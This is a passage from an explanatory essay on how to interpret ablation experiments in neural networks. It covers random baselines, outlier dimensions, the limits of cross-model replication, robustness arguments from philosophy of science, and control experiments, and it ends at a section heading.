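Suppose a researcher picks v at random in a space of d dimensions. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because it is as likely to be negative as positive. When we expand (h · v)² and take the average over random directions, only the squared terms remain:

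average of (h · v)² = h₁²/d + h₂²/d + … = ‖h‖²/d

A random direction thus removes 1/d of the squared length on average. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.024%.

A direction that a researcher has chosen for its role in the model can remove far more. For a fixed direction v and many different activation vectors,

average of (h · v)² = variance of h · v + (average of h · v)²

Ablating a direction v removes a lot from the activations if they vary a lot along v, or if they all have a large constant component along it. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the largest massive activation accounts for 74% of the squared length of the first token's vector. Ablating that one direction removes about 3,000 times as much squared length as ablating a random one. If the model then fails and the random ablation has no effect, the difference in size alone could explain the result.

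*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) gives an example that replicated across 29 models. For each of 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, Henry took the difference between a model's average activation on sentences that express the concept and its average on matched sentences that don't. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, ablating this direction reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random directions in every combination.

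Henry warns that the random baseline "measures dimensionality rather than concept structure". For models of these widths (d), 1/d lies between 0.020% and 0.195%, so a baseline of 0.07% is about what chance would produce. The concept direction was typically about 2,550 times as effective as a random one, but this ratio roughly doubles when model width doubles, so Henry doesn't treat it as a measure of effect size.

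The unanimous result shows that removing just any direction would not destroy the separation, but this was already likely because a random direction removes almost nothing. The concept direction also has an advantage by definition, because it is the difference between the two group averages, and removing it at the layer where it was measured makes them coincide, whatever the model uses it for. Henry left out 21 other combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which the ablation failed to reduce the separation. Henry also measured only the separation between activations, not whether the models' behaviour changed.

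Random directions are a weak comparison even when the disturbance is equally large. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved GPT-2 small's activations the same distance along different directions. Random directions that matched the variances and correlations of real activations changed the model's predictions more than uniformly random ones did. These experiments added vectors instead of removing components, but later layers would probably respond to an ablation in a similar way. Removing a high-variance direction may therefore do more harm than removing a random one, partly because it removes more of the activation and partly because later layers are more sensitive to changes along that direction.

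Lee and Heimersheim also show that a published finding can depend on which random directions are used for comparison. An earlier researcher had found that replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than moving them the same distance in a uniformly random direction, and had called the reconstruction errors pathological. Much of the gap disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim used the more realistic random directions, although the results varied considerably between layers.

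### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension, also called an outlier feature, is an entry of the activation vector that is unusually large on most inputs. Setting it to zero is a directional ablation along one axis.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, zeroed the normalisation weights for outlier dimensions in every layer of six BERT-type models, which predict missing words. In RoBERTa, removing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while removing two random dimensions gave an average loss of 2.00. The loss rose in the other five models too, and Kovaleva and colleagues report similar effects in BART, XLNet, ELECTRA and GPT-2. As in the experiments on massive activations, the random dimensions matched the outliers in number but not in size.

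They then removed BERT-base's two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, after training the model further on particular tasks. Removing dimension 381 lowered its score on judging whether sentences are grammatical by 22.2 points, and its score on rating how similar two sentences are by only 4.4. Removing dimension 308 lowered the grammar score by 2.2 points and the similarity score by 23.4. Dimension 381's effect is much broader than grammar, because removing it also lowered scores by over 10 points on inference between sentences and on detecting duplicate questions. A researcher who saw only the grammar and similarity results might have concluded that the model has one dimension for grammar and another for similarity.

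When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both dimensions before the further training, BERT lost no more than 2.9 points on any task. BERT can therefore learn the tasks without these dimensions, and it fails only when they are removed after it has learned a task with them in place. Similarly, a trained Llama model fails when its massive activations are removed, though a model trained differently never develops them.

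Outlier dimensions may still have a function. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them in BERT to token frequency. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight newer models and propose that outlier dimensions there make the models more likely to predict common words. They zeroed these dimensions and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next word of 50,000 passages and how many different tokens it predicted in total.

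| Model | Dimensions zeroed | Accuracy, intact → ablated | Different tokens predicted, intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
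| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. That control has the usual weakness, but Macocco and colleagues have other evidence. The ablation comes at the end of the network, where one matrix multiplication turns the activations into a score for each token, so no later layers receive off-distribution inputs. Each dimension contributes one term to each score, and they could measure those terms directly. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the scores of certain common words as the other 5,084 dimensions together. When they zeroed all but the outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

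This evidence supports the proposed function in the first five models in the table. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel out, which may be why removing them has so little effect. Stable-12B lost more accuracy than any other model, but the ablation made its predictions less varied, the opposite of what the proposed function implies. Stable-12B therefore doesn't seem to have the mechanism, although it would have looked like the strongest replication if judged by accuracy alone.

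## Why different models break in the same way, and what replication can prove

Someone who looked only at accuracy could misread the Stable-12B result, and testing more models doesn't necessarily correct that kind of mistake. To argue from replication, a researcher must assume that a low score means the same thing in every model, that they removed the same part each time, and that the models are separate enough to count as independent evidence. Any of these assumptions can be false. Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing except the claimed mechanism would make the effect recur.

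### When two models agree because both are guessing

Besides perplexity, Sun and colleagues measured the accuracy of the LLaMA2 models on five tests. With the massive activations at zero, average accuracy was 36.75% in LLaMA2-7B and 37.50% in LLaMA2-13B. The two scores are less than a point apart, which looks like a close replication. But three of the tests (BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande) offer two possible answers to each question, and the other two (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) usually offer four. A model that guessed uniformly would therefore average

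(50 + 50 + 50 + 25 + 25) / 5 = 40%

Both models had reached the floor, the score a model gets by guessing, so their close agreement shows only that both had stopped working. They could score slightly below 40% because a broken model needn't guess uniformly. For example, if 60% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that always answers "no" scores 40% instead of 50%.

The sizes of the two drops are no more informative. The intact models scored 68.95% and 71.94%, so they lost 32.2 and 34.4 points. The larger model lost slightly more mainly because it started further above the floor. The two damaged models differed widely in perplexity, which has no such floor. Two models that both fell from 70% to 55% would be better evidence of a similar effect, because either could have fallen further.

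A floor can also make general damage look specific. Suppose an ablation ruins a model completely, and a researcher compares its scores on a grammar test and a control test, both with two possible answers per question. The intact model scored 90% on grammar and 60% on the control, and the ruined model scores at the chance level of 50% on both. Grammar fell by 40 points and the control by only 10, so the ablated part looks like a grammar mechanism. The same false result will appear in any other model that scores much higher on grammar than on the control before an ablation ruins it.

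### Matching parts across models

To repeat an ablation in a second model, a researcher needs a rule for finding the corresponding part. A head's number doesn't help, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, emerge at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott thinks that only the shared function is necessary for two circuits to be the same, but that the other similarities can strengthen the case.

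To try out this scheme, Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each model used the same design and training data but different random seeds. At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models ten English stories and measured how much each head attended to the token just before the current one.

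Previous-token heads emerged at nearly the same time in every run, around training step 1,000, when the models had trained on about 2 billion of their roughly 300 billion tokens. The growth curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they weren't. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads put more attention on the previous token. The heads' location was much less consistent. Even in the smallest model, they tended to appear in one layer in some runs and in the next layer in others.

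These results support the hope of finding corresponding parts in different models, but they also suggest why an ablation might do similar damage in all of them. Information about the previous token helps a model predict the next one in almost any text, so training produces heads that supply it. Removing those heads should harm many abilities in many models.

Trott measured only where the heads attend and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they contribute to the models' predictions. Xu's experiments show that heads with corresponding attention patterns can affect the same task differently in different models. Ablating previous-token heads nearly destroyed indirect object identification in Pythia 1B but improved it in OLMo and OLMoE.

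The same problem arises with massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them at words such as "and" and "of" in LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, but found none at such words in the two smaller LLaMA2 models. Two researchers who zero a model's massive activations may therefore alter different kinds of token, even if they use models from the same family.

### What separately trained models share

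According to Trott, known influences on a model's mechanisms include its architecture, training data and initial weights. Two separately trained models normally start from different weights, but they can have almost everything else in common. This matters because several common features of language models can produce the same ablation effect in all of them.

One reason different models break in the same way is residual addition, which carries a change in an early layer into the input of every later layer, while a change in the last layer affects only the final output. Suppose a researcher thinks that some behaviour depends on early heads, ablates early heads in six models, and finds a large effect in each. The heads' position could explain all six results, because an early change can disrupt more of the layers that follow.

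Normalisation can spread the damage to values that the researcher didn't touch, as in the LLaMA2-7B example, where zeroing two huge entries inflated all the others. Any model that combines this kind of normalisation with a few huge entries can be damaged in the same way, whatever those entries are for.

Softmax has a comparable effect within an attention head, because attention that no longer goes to a sink has to go to other tokens. The attention mechanism may also explain why different models develop sinks in the same place. Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations tend to occur at the first token because it is the only token available at every position in a text. Independently developed models can therefore be vulnerable at the same token.

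The models also learn from similar text and are all trained to predict the next token. To do this, they have to learn which words are common and how to put together words that span several tokens. Almost every competent model will have parts that help with these jobs, and removing them will probably lower its scores on many benchmarks. A shared objective may also lead models to learn the same specialised mechanisms, so it doesn't rule out that an effect comes from one. But it makes an effect likely to recur whether the removed part is specialised or general.

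Some models have even more in common because one descends from the other. Qin and colleagues found that zeroing a few neurons ruined both Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but DeepSeek made the second model by training the first one further, so they are hardly independent cases. Trott points out that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests determine which models people build. Ten open models may include several from one family and others that copy its design.

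The researcher's methods can also produce the same effect in different models. An error in the intervention code will recur in every model the researcher runs it on. A shared metric can make the results agree by giving every damaged model the lowest possible score. The rule for selecting parts deserves particular care, because it can guarantee that the researcher finds something to report in every model.

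The earlier figure of one in 160,000 for four false positives in a row assumes that the researcher picks a single part of each model in advance. Suppose instead that the researcher tests all 144 heads in each model and reports the one with the largest effect. If each head independently has a 2% chance of an impressive result by luck, the probability that at least one head in a model looks impressive is

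1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.95

All four models will then contain a head that looks impressive about 80% of the time, even if no head does anything special. Retesting the chosen heads on new prompts would remove most of this luck. Retesting wouldn't help if the selection rule favours parts whose removal really does general damage. Rules that pick the largest activations or the highest-variance directions may well do this.

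### What each further model adds

A calculation with Bayes's theorem shows how much a repeated result can prove. Suppose that a part of a model either performs the claimed computation, causes general damage when removed, or has no systematic effect, so that any drop in the behaviour is due to chance. Suppose these hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that removing the part makes the behaviour drop with probability 0.95 under each of the first two and 0.2 under the third. These numbers are made up for illustration.

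If the behaviour drops in one model, the probability of the mechanism is

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.38 / 0.725 ≈ 0.52

If it drops in all of n models, and the results are independent under each hypothesis, the probability becomes

0.4 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.4 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.2ⁿ)

As n grows, the chance term shrinks much faster than the others. The factor 0.95ⁿ in the remaining terms cancels out, leaving 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. The probability can't rise above that limit, however many models the researcher adds.

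Replication is good evidence against chance here, since after three models the probability of chance is only 0.4%. But the drop is equally likely under the mechanism and general damage hypotheses, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 3. A model in which the behaviour doesn't drop wouldn't change those odds either, because that result has a probability of 0.05 under both.

The limit depends on how plausible general damage was initially. If general damage had a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the mechanism still had 0.4, the limit would be 0.8. Removing massive activations or heads in the first layer often does general damage, so general damage should have a high prior for them. Repeated drops are therefore least useful for these parts, even though removing them produces drops most reliably.

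Now suppose that the researcher looks for a selective pattern, in which the claimed behaviour fails and suitable control behaviours survive. Let the probability of this pattern be 0.8 under the mechanism, 0.1 under general damage and 0.05 under chance. One model with the pattern raises the probability of the mechanism to

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.03 + 0.015) ≈ 0.88

That is already much more than any number of models with a mere drop could achieve. With three models, it becomes

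(0.4 × 0.8³) / (0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.3 × 0.1³ + 0.3 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.998

The term 0.1³ is correct only if general damage produces the pattern independently in each model. A shared cause of false selectivity would break that independence. In the grammar example, the pattern came from a control test that was harder than the grammar test, and the researcher would probably use the same two tests on every model.

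Suppose the comparison has a 10% chance of having a fault of this kind, and that under general damage a faulty comparison gives a selective result in every model while a sound one never does. The probability of three selective results under general damage is then 0.1 instead of 0.001. The table gives the probability of the mechanism under each set of assumptions.

| Models that all show the result | Any drop | Selective pattern, independent errors | Selective pattern, shared fault possible |
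|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.57 | over 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.57 | over 0.999 | 0.59 |

If the comparison might have a fault that all the models share, finding the pattern in a second model slightly raises the probability of the mechanism, because chance becomes a less likely explanation. Finding it in further models then lowers that probability. We assume that a true mechanism fails to show the pattern in one model out of five, whereas a faulty comparison always shows it, so ten successes out of ten start to suggest a faulty comparison. The probability falls this way only if the mechanism's failures are independent across models. If the mechanism instead showed the pattern in all models or in none, its probability would level off at about 0.91.

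A less likely fault still matters. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the comparison is faulty, and that if it is sound, general damage produces the pattern in each model independently with a probability of 10%. After three models show the pattern, the probability that the mechanism hypothesis is wrong is about 1.6%, roughly ten times what it would be if a fault were impossible. The researcher would then learn more by checking the comparison than by testing a fourth model.

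The calculation also treats "the mechanism" as a single hypothesis, although a part may support a behaviour through a different computation from the one claimed. If half of the 0.4 prior belongs to a rival computation in the same part, and both predict the selective pattern equally well, no number of models can raise the probability of the claimed computation above 0.5.

### Robust results and illusory ones

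Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent approaches produce it. The population biologist Richard Levins made the idea prominent in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". By lies he meant mathematical models of nature, each of which simplifies in its own way. If they all lead to the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

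Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements, experiments and even the senses. Suppose each of m independent arguments for a conclusion has a probability p₀ of failing. The probability that all of them fail is

p₀ᵐ

so three arguments that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only 0.1% of the time. But suppose all three rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. Then the probability that they all fail can't be less than 5%, even if someone adds a hundred more arguments of the same kind. Wimsatt calls the resulting mistake illusory robustness, and warns that good investigators can overlook it for a long time.

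Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that group selection rarely matters. This conclusion looked robust because the models made mostly different simplifying assumptions and came from both biologists who were sympathetic to group selection and biologists who were sceptical of it. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection often overwhelmed individual selection in the opposite direction.

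Wade found that each of the twelve mathematical models made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more. Wimsatt thinks the biologists overlooked the problem because they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

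Ablation research also has shared habits, such as replacing activations with zero and matching random controls only in number, so different teams can make the same mistake without copying each other. Wimsatt recommends looking for the conditions under which a result fails and explaining the failures. For massive activations, this means studying OPT-6.7B, Phi-4 and Falcon-2-11B, which zeroing hardly affects. Finding out why these models don't collapse would reveal more about the cause of the collapse than reproducing it in another Llama model.

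Whether robustness confirms anything is disputed. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) argue that a result implied by several mathematical models must be true if at least one of the models is true, but that the models' agreement guarantees nothing if all of them are false, as simplified models usually are. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, summarises them as claiming that robustness analysis is a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

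Levins replied that his mathematical models share a core, which may be true, but differ in their other assumptions. If the same result follows however those other assumptions vary, we have reason to think that it follows from the core. Observation still has to establish whether the core is true. Weisberg defends a similar position and argues that such robust results have some confirmation even without direct evidence.

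The complaint that robustness isn't empirical has less force against ablation studies, because each ablation is an experiment on a real network. But Levins's reply raises a problem for the argument from replication. If an effect recurs in many language models, something in their common core probably causes it. That core may include the claimed mechanism, but it certainly includes design features such as residual addition and softmax attention. Testing more models with the same core can't show which of these is responsible. A researcher would need models that share the claimed mechanism but differ in the suspected design feature, or models that share the feature but differ in the mechanism.

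Later philosophers have disagreed about what independence requires. Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguishes evidence that relies on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. Menon argues that the first kind is not enough for a robustness argument, though many people assume it is, and that such evidence can even support a hypothesis less when combined. In the last column of the table above, for example, five selective results support the mechanism less than one does. Those results could come from models made by five different developers and still share the faulty comparison.

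*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) goes further and argues that one influential defence of robustness requires a kind of probabilistic independence that the results of mathematical models can't have. It also finds a more plausible version of the argument unsound in most cases, if not all. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) notes that Bayesian accounts of robustness typically rely on probabilistic independence. Ablation studies can be useful without perfect independence, but researchers who multiply small probabilities across models, as in the calculation with 0.1³, should explain why one model's errors would be unrelated to another's.

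### Effects that transfer without their interpretation

In related work on causal inference, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research needs this kind of theory but has largely not adopted it. They give the example of a vector that makes one language model more honest on certain prompts. Anyone who wants to rely on the vector with other prompts or models first needs some reason to think that the relevant differences won't change its effect.

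In a simple case, suppose that two groups of models differ in how often they have some property z, and in nothing else that affects the result of an ablation. The probability of a collapse in the new group is

P*(collapse | ablation) = Σ P(collapse | ablation, z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z, and P* refers to the new group. For example, z could be the profile that Owen and colleagues associated with the worst damage, a sudden early rise in the massive activations followed by a plateau. Suppose, purely for illustration, that zeroing ruins 90% of models with that profile and 10% of the others. If 80% of the models in the original group have the profile, we should expect 74% of that group to collapse. In a new group where only 20% have it, we should expect 26%.

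No term in this formula refers to what the massive activations compute, so a researcher could predict the effect correctly in the new group while being completely wrong about the mechanism. Suppose the researcher tested LLaMA2 only on arithmetic, concluded that massive activations encode the numbers in a problem, and predicted that zeroing them would also ruin arithmetic in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The prediction would very likely come true, because the zeroing ruins that model's ability to predict text in general.

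In that example, the effect has transferred from one model to another, but the interpretation was already wrong for the first. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means, LLaMA2-7B scored 68.94% on the five tests and LLaMA2-13B scored 71.92%, almost exactly the same as when intact. This counts against that interpretation. Predicting the collapse in LLaMA-3.2-3B adds evidence that models of this kind need their massive activations, but no evidence that the activations encode numbers.

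Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder of causation to explain why this mistake is easy to make. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a model's activations predict that it will refuse a request. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a request it actually answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself establish a claim on a higher one. An ablation is an intervention, so it provides evidence on the middle rung, and repeating it in ten more models provides more evidence on that same rung.

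Moving up the ladder isn't always enough, because several explanations may fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that we can't distinguish by looking at them or weighing them. Weighing the filings again on ten different scales wouldn't help, but a magnet would. The test for a selective pattern has the same role as the magnet in the three-hypothesis calculation.

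Researchers' wording can make it hard to tell an effect from its interpretation. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the kind of evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to say more than the method had established. This figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers sometimes use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

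Some researchers judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task. For some tasks, knowing the effect is enough. An engineer who wants to compress a language model needs to know that zeroing its massive activations may ruin it, but doesn't need to know why. The interpretation matters more to someone who wants to remove a harmful ability without damaging the rest of the model. If the ability disappears only because the ablation has done general damage, the intervention may be useless even if it removes the ability in every model.

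## Controls that separate general damage from a specific effect

Unlike a repeated drop in performance, a control can distinguish a mechanism from general damage if the two explanations predict different results for it. Each control rules out only some of the ways an ablation can do harm, so a paper may include several and still leave general damage as a possible explanation.

### A different replacement value

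Repeating an ablation with a different replacement value tests whether the first replacement value caused the damage. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, ran this test on registers, the extra tokens in some image transformers. They tested the models on classifying images, finding the same spot in two images, and labelling regions of an image. The table gives the scores of a small DINOv3 model, in per cent.

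| Registers replaced with | Classifying | Matching spots | Labelling regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Their mean | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

Only zeroing did any real harm. The model seems to need plausible register values in those positions, but they don't have to come from the current image. Zeroing lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 points in this model and by 36.5 points in a larger DINOv3, so someone who used only zero ablation would have replicated a misleading result very closely.

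When Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random image tokens in the small models, scores fell by at most about one point. This control rules out the possibility that any four tokens matter as much as the registers, but it wouldn't have exposed the problem, because zero may be a much stranger value for a register than for an ordinary token.

Some ablation effects persist when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% and an arithmetic score by 60.2%, while mean ablation lowered them by 36.3% and 55.4%. A general score fell by only 1.0% with either method, and ablating five random heads had little effect on arithmetic. An arbitrary replacement value and damage to the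 whole model therefore poorly explain the effect. These results don't show whether the heads do the arithmetic or only move the digits to other parts of the model that do it.

Comparing two replacement values is a weak control if the values are nearly the same. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing some of a model's weights with setting them to the average weight, and finds similar effects. The average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so the two lesions were almost identical. The paper sensibly draws only a narrow conclusion from their agreement.

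Replacement methods that agree in one kind of test may also disagree in another. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample replacement gave results within seven points of each other when the experiment removed the circuit. When it kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A paper that claims a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour therefore needs to check separately whether its result depends on the replacement value.

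Even a sensible replacement value leaves one major source of general damage, because mean ablation still removes information that many tasks may need.

### Random parts, and what to match them on

Researchers often compare the chosen parts with random ones. What the comparison excludes depends on how they match the two.

| Random parts matched by | Explanation excluded | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|
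| Number | Removing any few parts would do this much harm | The chosen parts have larger outputs, lie in earlier layers or serve more tasks |
| Number and layer | Most parts at that depth matter this much | The chosen parts have larger outputs or serve more tasks than their neighbours |
| Size of the change | Any change this large at this place would do it | Later layers are more sensitive to changes in this direction, or many tasks use what it carries |
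| Variance removed | Removing any direction along which activations vary this much would do it | Many tasks use what this direction carries |

Matching by number is the most common choice and usually the weakest. Xu's results for OLMo show that matching by layer can make a large difference when the chosen heads are in the first layer. Matching by size matters most for directions, because a random direction normally removes almost nothing. One remedy, described in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) for experiments that add a vector to switch a model's language, is to scale the random vectors to the same length as the real one.

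In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) applied the same idea to ablation. MambaVision is a family of image-recognition models that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output with its mean changes the residual stream by some vector. For comparison, they shuffled the entries of that vector and added the result instead. For example, (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). Both vectors have length √10 and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer matches what the block computed.

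In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled changes reduced accuracy about as much as the real ablations did. Averaged over 12 blocks, the two differed by 0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval that included zero and extended 0.044 points in one direction and 0.016 in the other. Ablating the block that looked most important reduced accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled changes at the same place reduced it by 1.29. The block's rank seems to reflect the size of the change and how fragile the network is there, rather than what the block computes.

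A result like this is convincing only if the method can detect content when content matters, so Kousar and Zia tested two image models without Mamba blocks. The content share in the table is 0 if shuffled changes reproduce the damage from every block, and 1 if the differences between real and shuffled changes are as large as the damage.

| Model | Average damage from one block (points) | Most by which a real ablation exceeded its shuffled control (points) | Content share |
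|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 0.91 |

The method clearly detects content in DeiT-Small. The comparison with Swin-T gives weaker support to the headline result. MambaVision's differences are small partly because its blocks do so little damage, and relative to that damage, content matters about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T, as Kousar and Zia acknowledge.

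MambaVision's attention blocks could still compute something useful despite this result. Ablating all six together caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks caused a 7.8-point drop, even when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage so that the changes still lined up with one another. The blocks appear to compensate for one another, which a test of single blocks would miss.

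Such a control can mislead if it uses too few random draws. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated damage due to content was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten. The control can also be unnatural itself. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of random entries, which preserves every entry's magnitude, and reached the same conclusion about MambaVision.

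A control that matches the size of an ablation's change can still differ in direction. If a real ablation does more harm than its shuffled version, later layers may be using the block's content, or they may be more sensitive to changes in that direction. Even if they use the content, the experiment can't show that only one ability depends on it.

### Held-out data, matched heads and a second task

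Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* combines several controls in one experiment on GPT-2 small. It begins with the coding error mentioned earlier. The ablation comes after the layer's output matrix, so it zeroes part of a mixture of all 12 heads instead of removing a single head.

Huang found this error in existing code. The mistake is easy to make because the code still runs and gives every head a score. Those scores correlated with the correct ones at only 0.057 in GPT-2 and 0.001 in DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same type. In both models, the faulty and correct methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang's remedy is a set of automatic tests that check that the ablation zeroes only the intended head's output and that switching it off restores the original result.

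Huang used the correct method to look for heads that help GPT-2 copy. In a typical prompt, such as "river stone cloud table. river stone cloud", the right continuation is "table". Huang used half of the 200 prompts to select the five heads whose removal did the most harm, and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. The score was the log-probability of the right word in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and the right word's probability could fall a lot without changing an answer.

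On the held-out prompts, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. This multiplies the word's probability by e^(−0.412), or about 0.66. This is an average over five separate ablations, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together. Huang compared it with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the random sets had as large an average effect.

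| Measurement | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying cost, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying cost, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying cost, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying cost minus arithmetic cost, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying cost minus arithmetic cost, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the difference between tasks | 0.078 | 0.001 |

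Held-out data rules out that the heads looked important only because of luck in the selection prompts. The scores of all 144 heads correlated at 0.974 between the two halves, so luck played little part. But general damage would be just as stable across sets of prompts. The held-out prompts also have the same form as the selection prompts, so they don't test other kinds of copying.

The controls for heads rule out the possibility that ablating any head, or most heads in the same layers, would do as much harm. But they too fail to rule out general damage, which is a reasonable suspicion here. Three of the five selected heads are in GPT-2's first layer and a fourth is in the second, and many tasks may depend on these early heads.

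To test for specificity, Huang measured how much the same ablations hurt simple addition. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by 0.139 nats, so removing a selected head must have hurt arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. Removing the selected heads still hurt copying far more than removing random heads did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274. The larger run weakened the claim that these heads are specific to copying.

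DistilGPT2 passed the same test easily. Removing a selected head there worsened arithmetic by only about 0.09 nats. But the heads are different in the two models, so this is not a successful replication of the claim. Huang writes that "this is not evidence the same head performs the same role across models". Huang also doesn't claim to know what the heads compute in either model, and did not repeat the ablations with mean or resampled values.

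The arithmetic task is the weakest part of the design because neither model answered a single addition correctly. Huang used log-probabilities because they can still fall when accuracy is zero, but ablation can't disrupt an ability to add that the model doesn't have. The heads might be important for translation or grammar, for example, even if ablating them barely changes the probability DistilGPT2 assigns to 12 after "7+5=". A task that both models could do would have been a better test.

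### An unrelated task with room to fall

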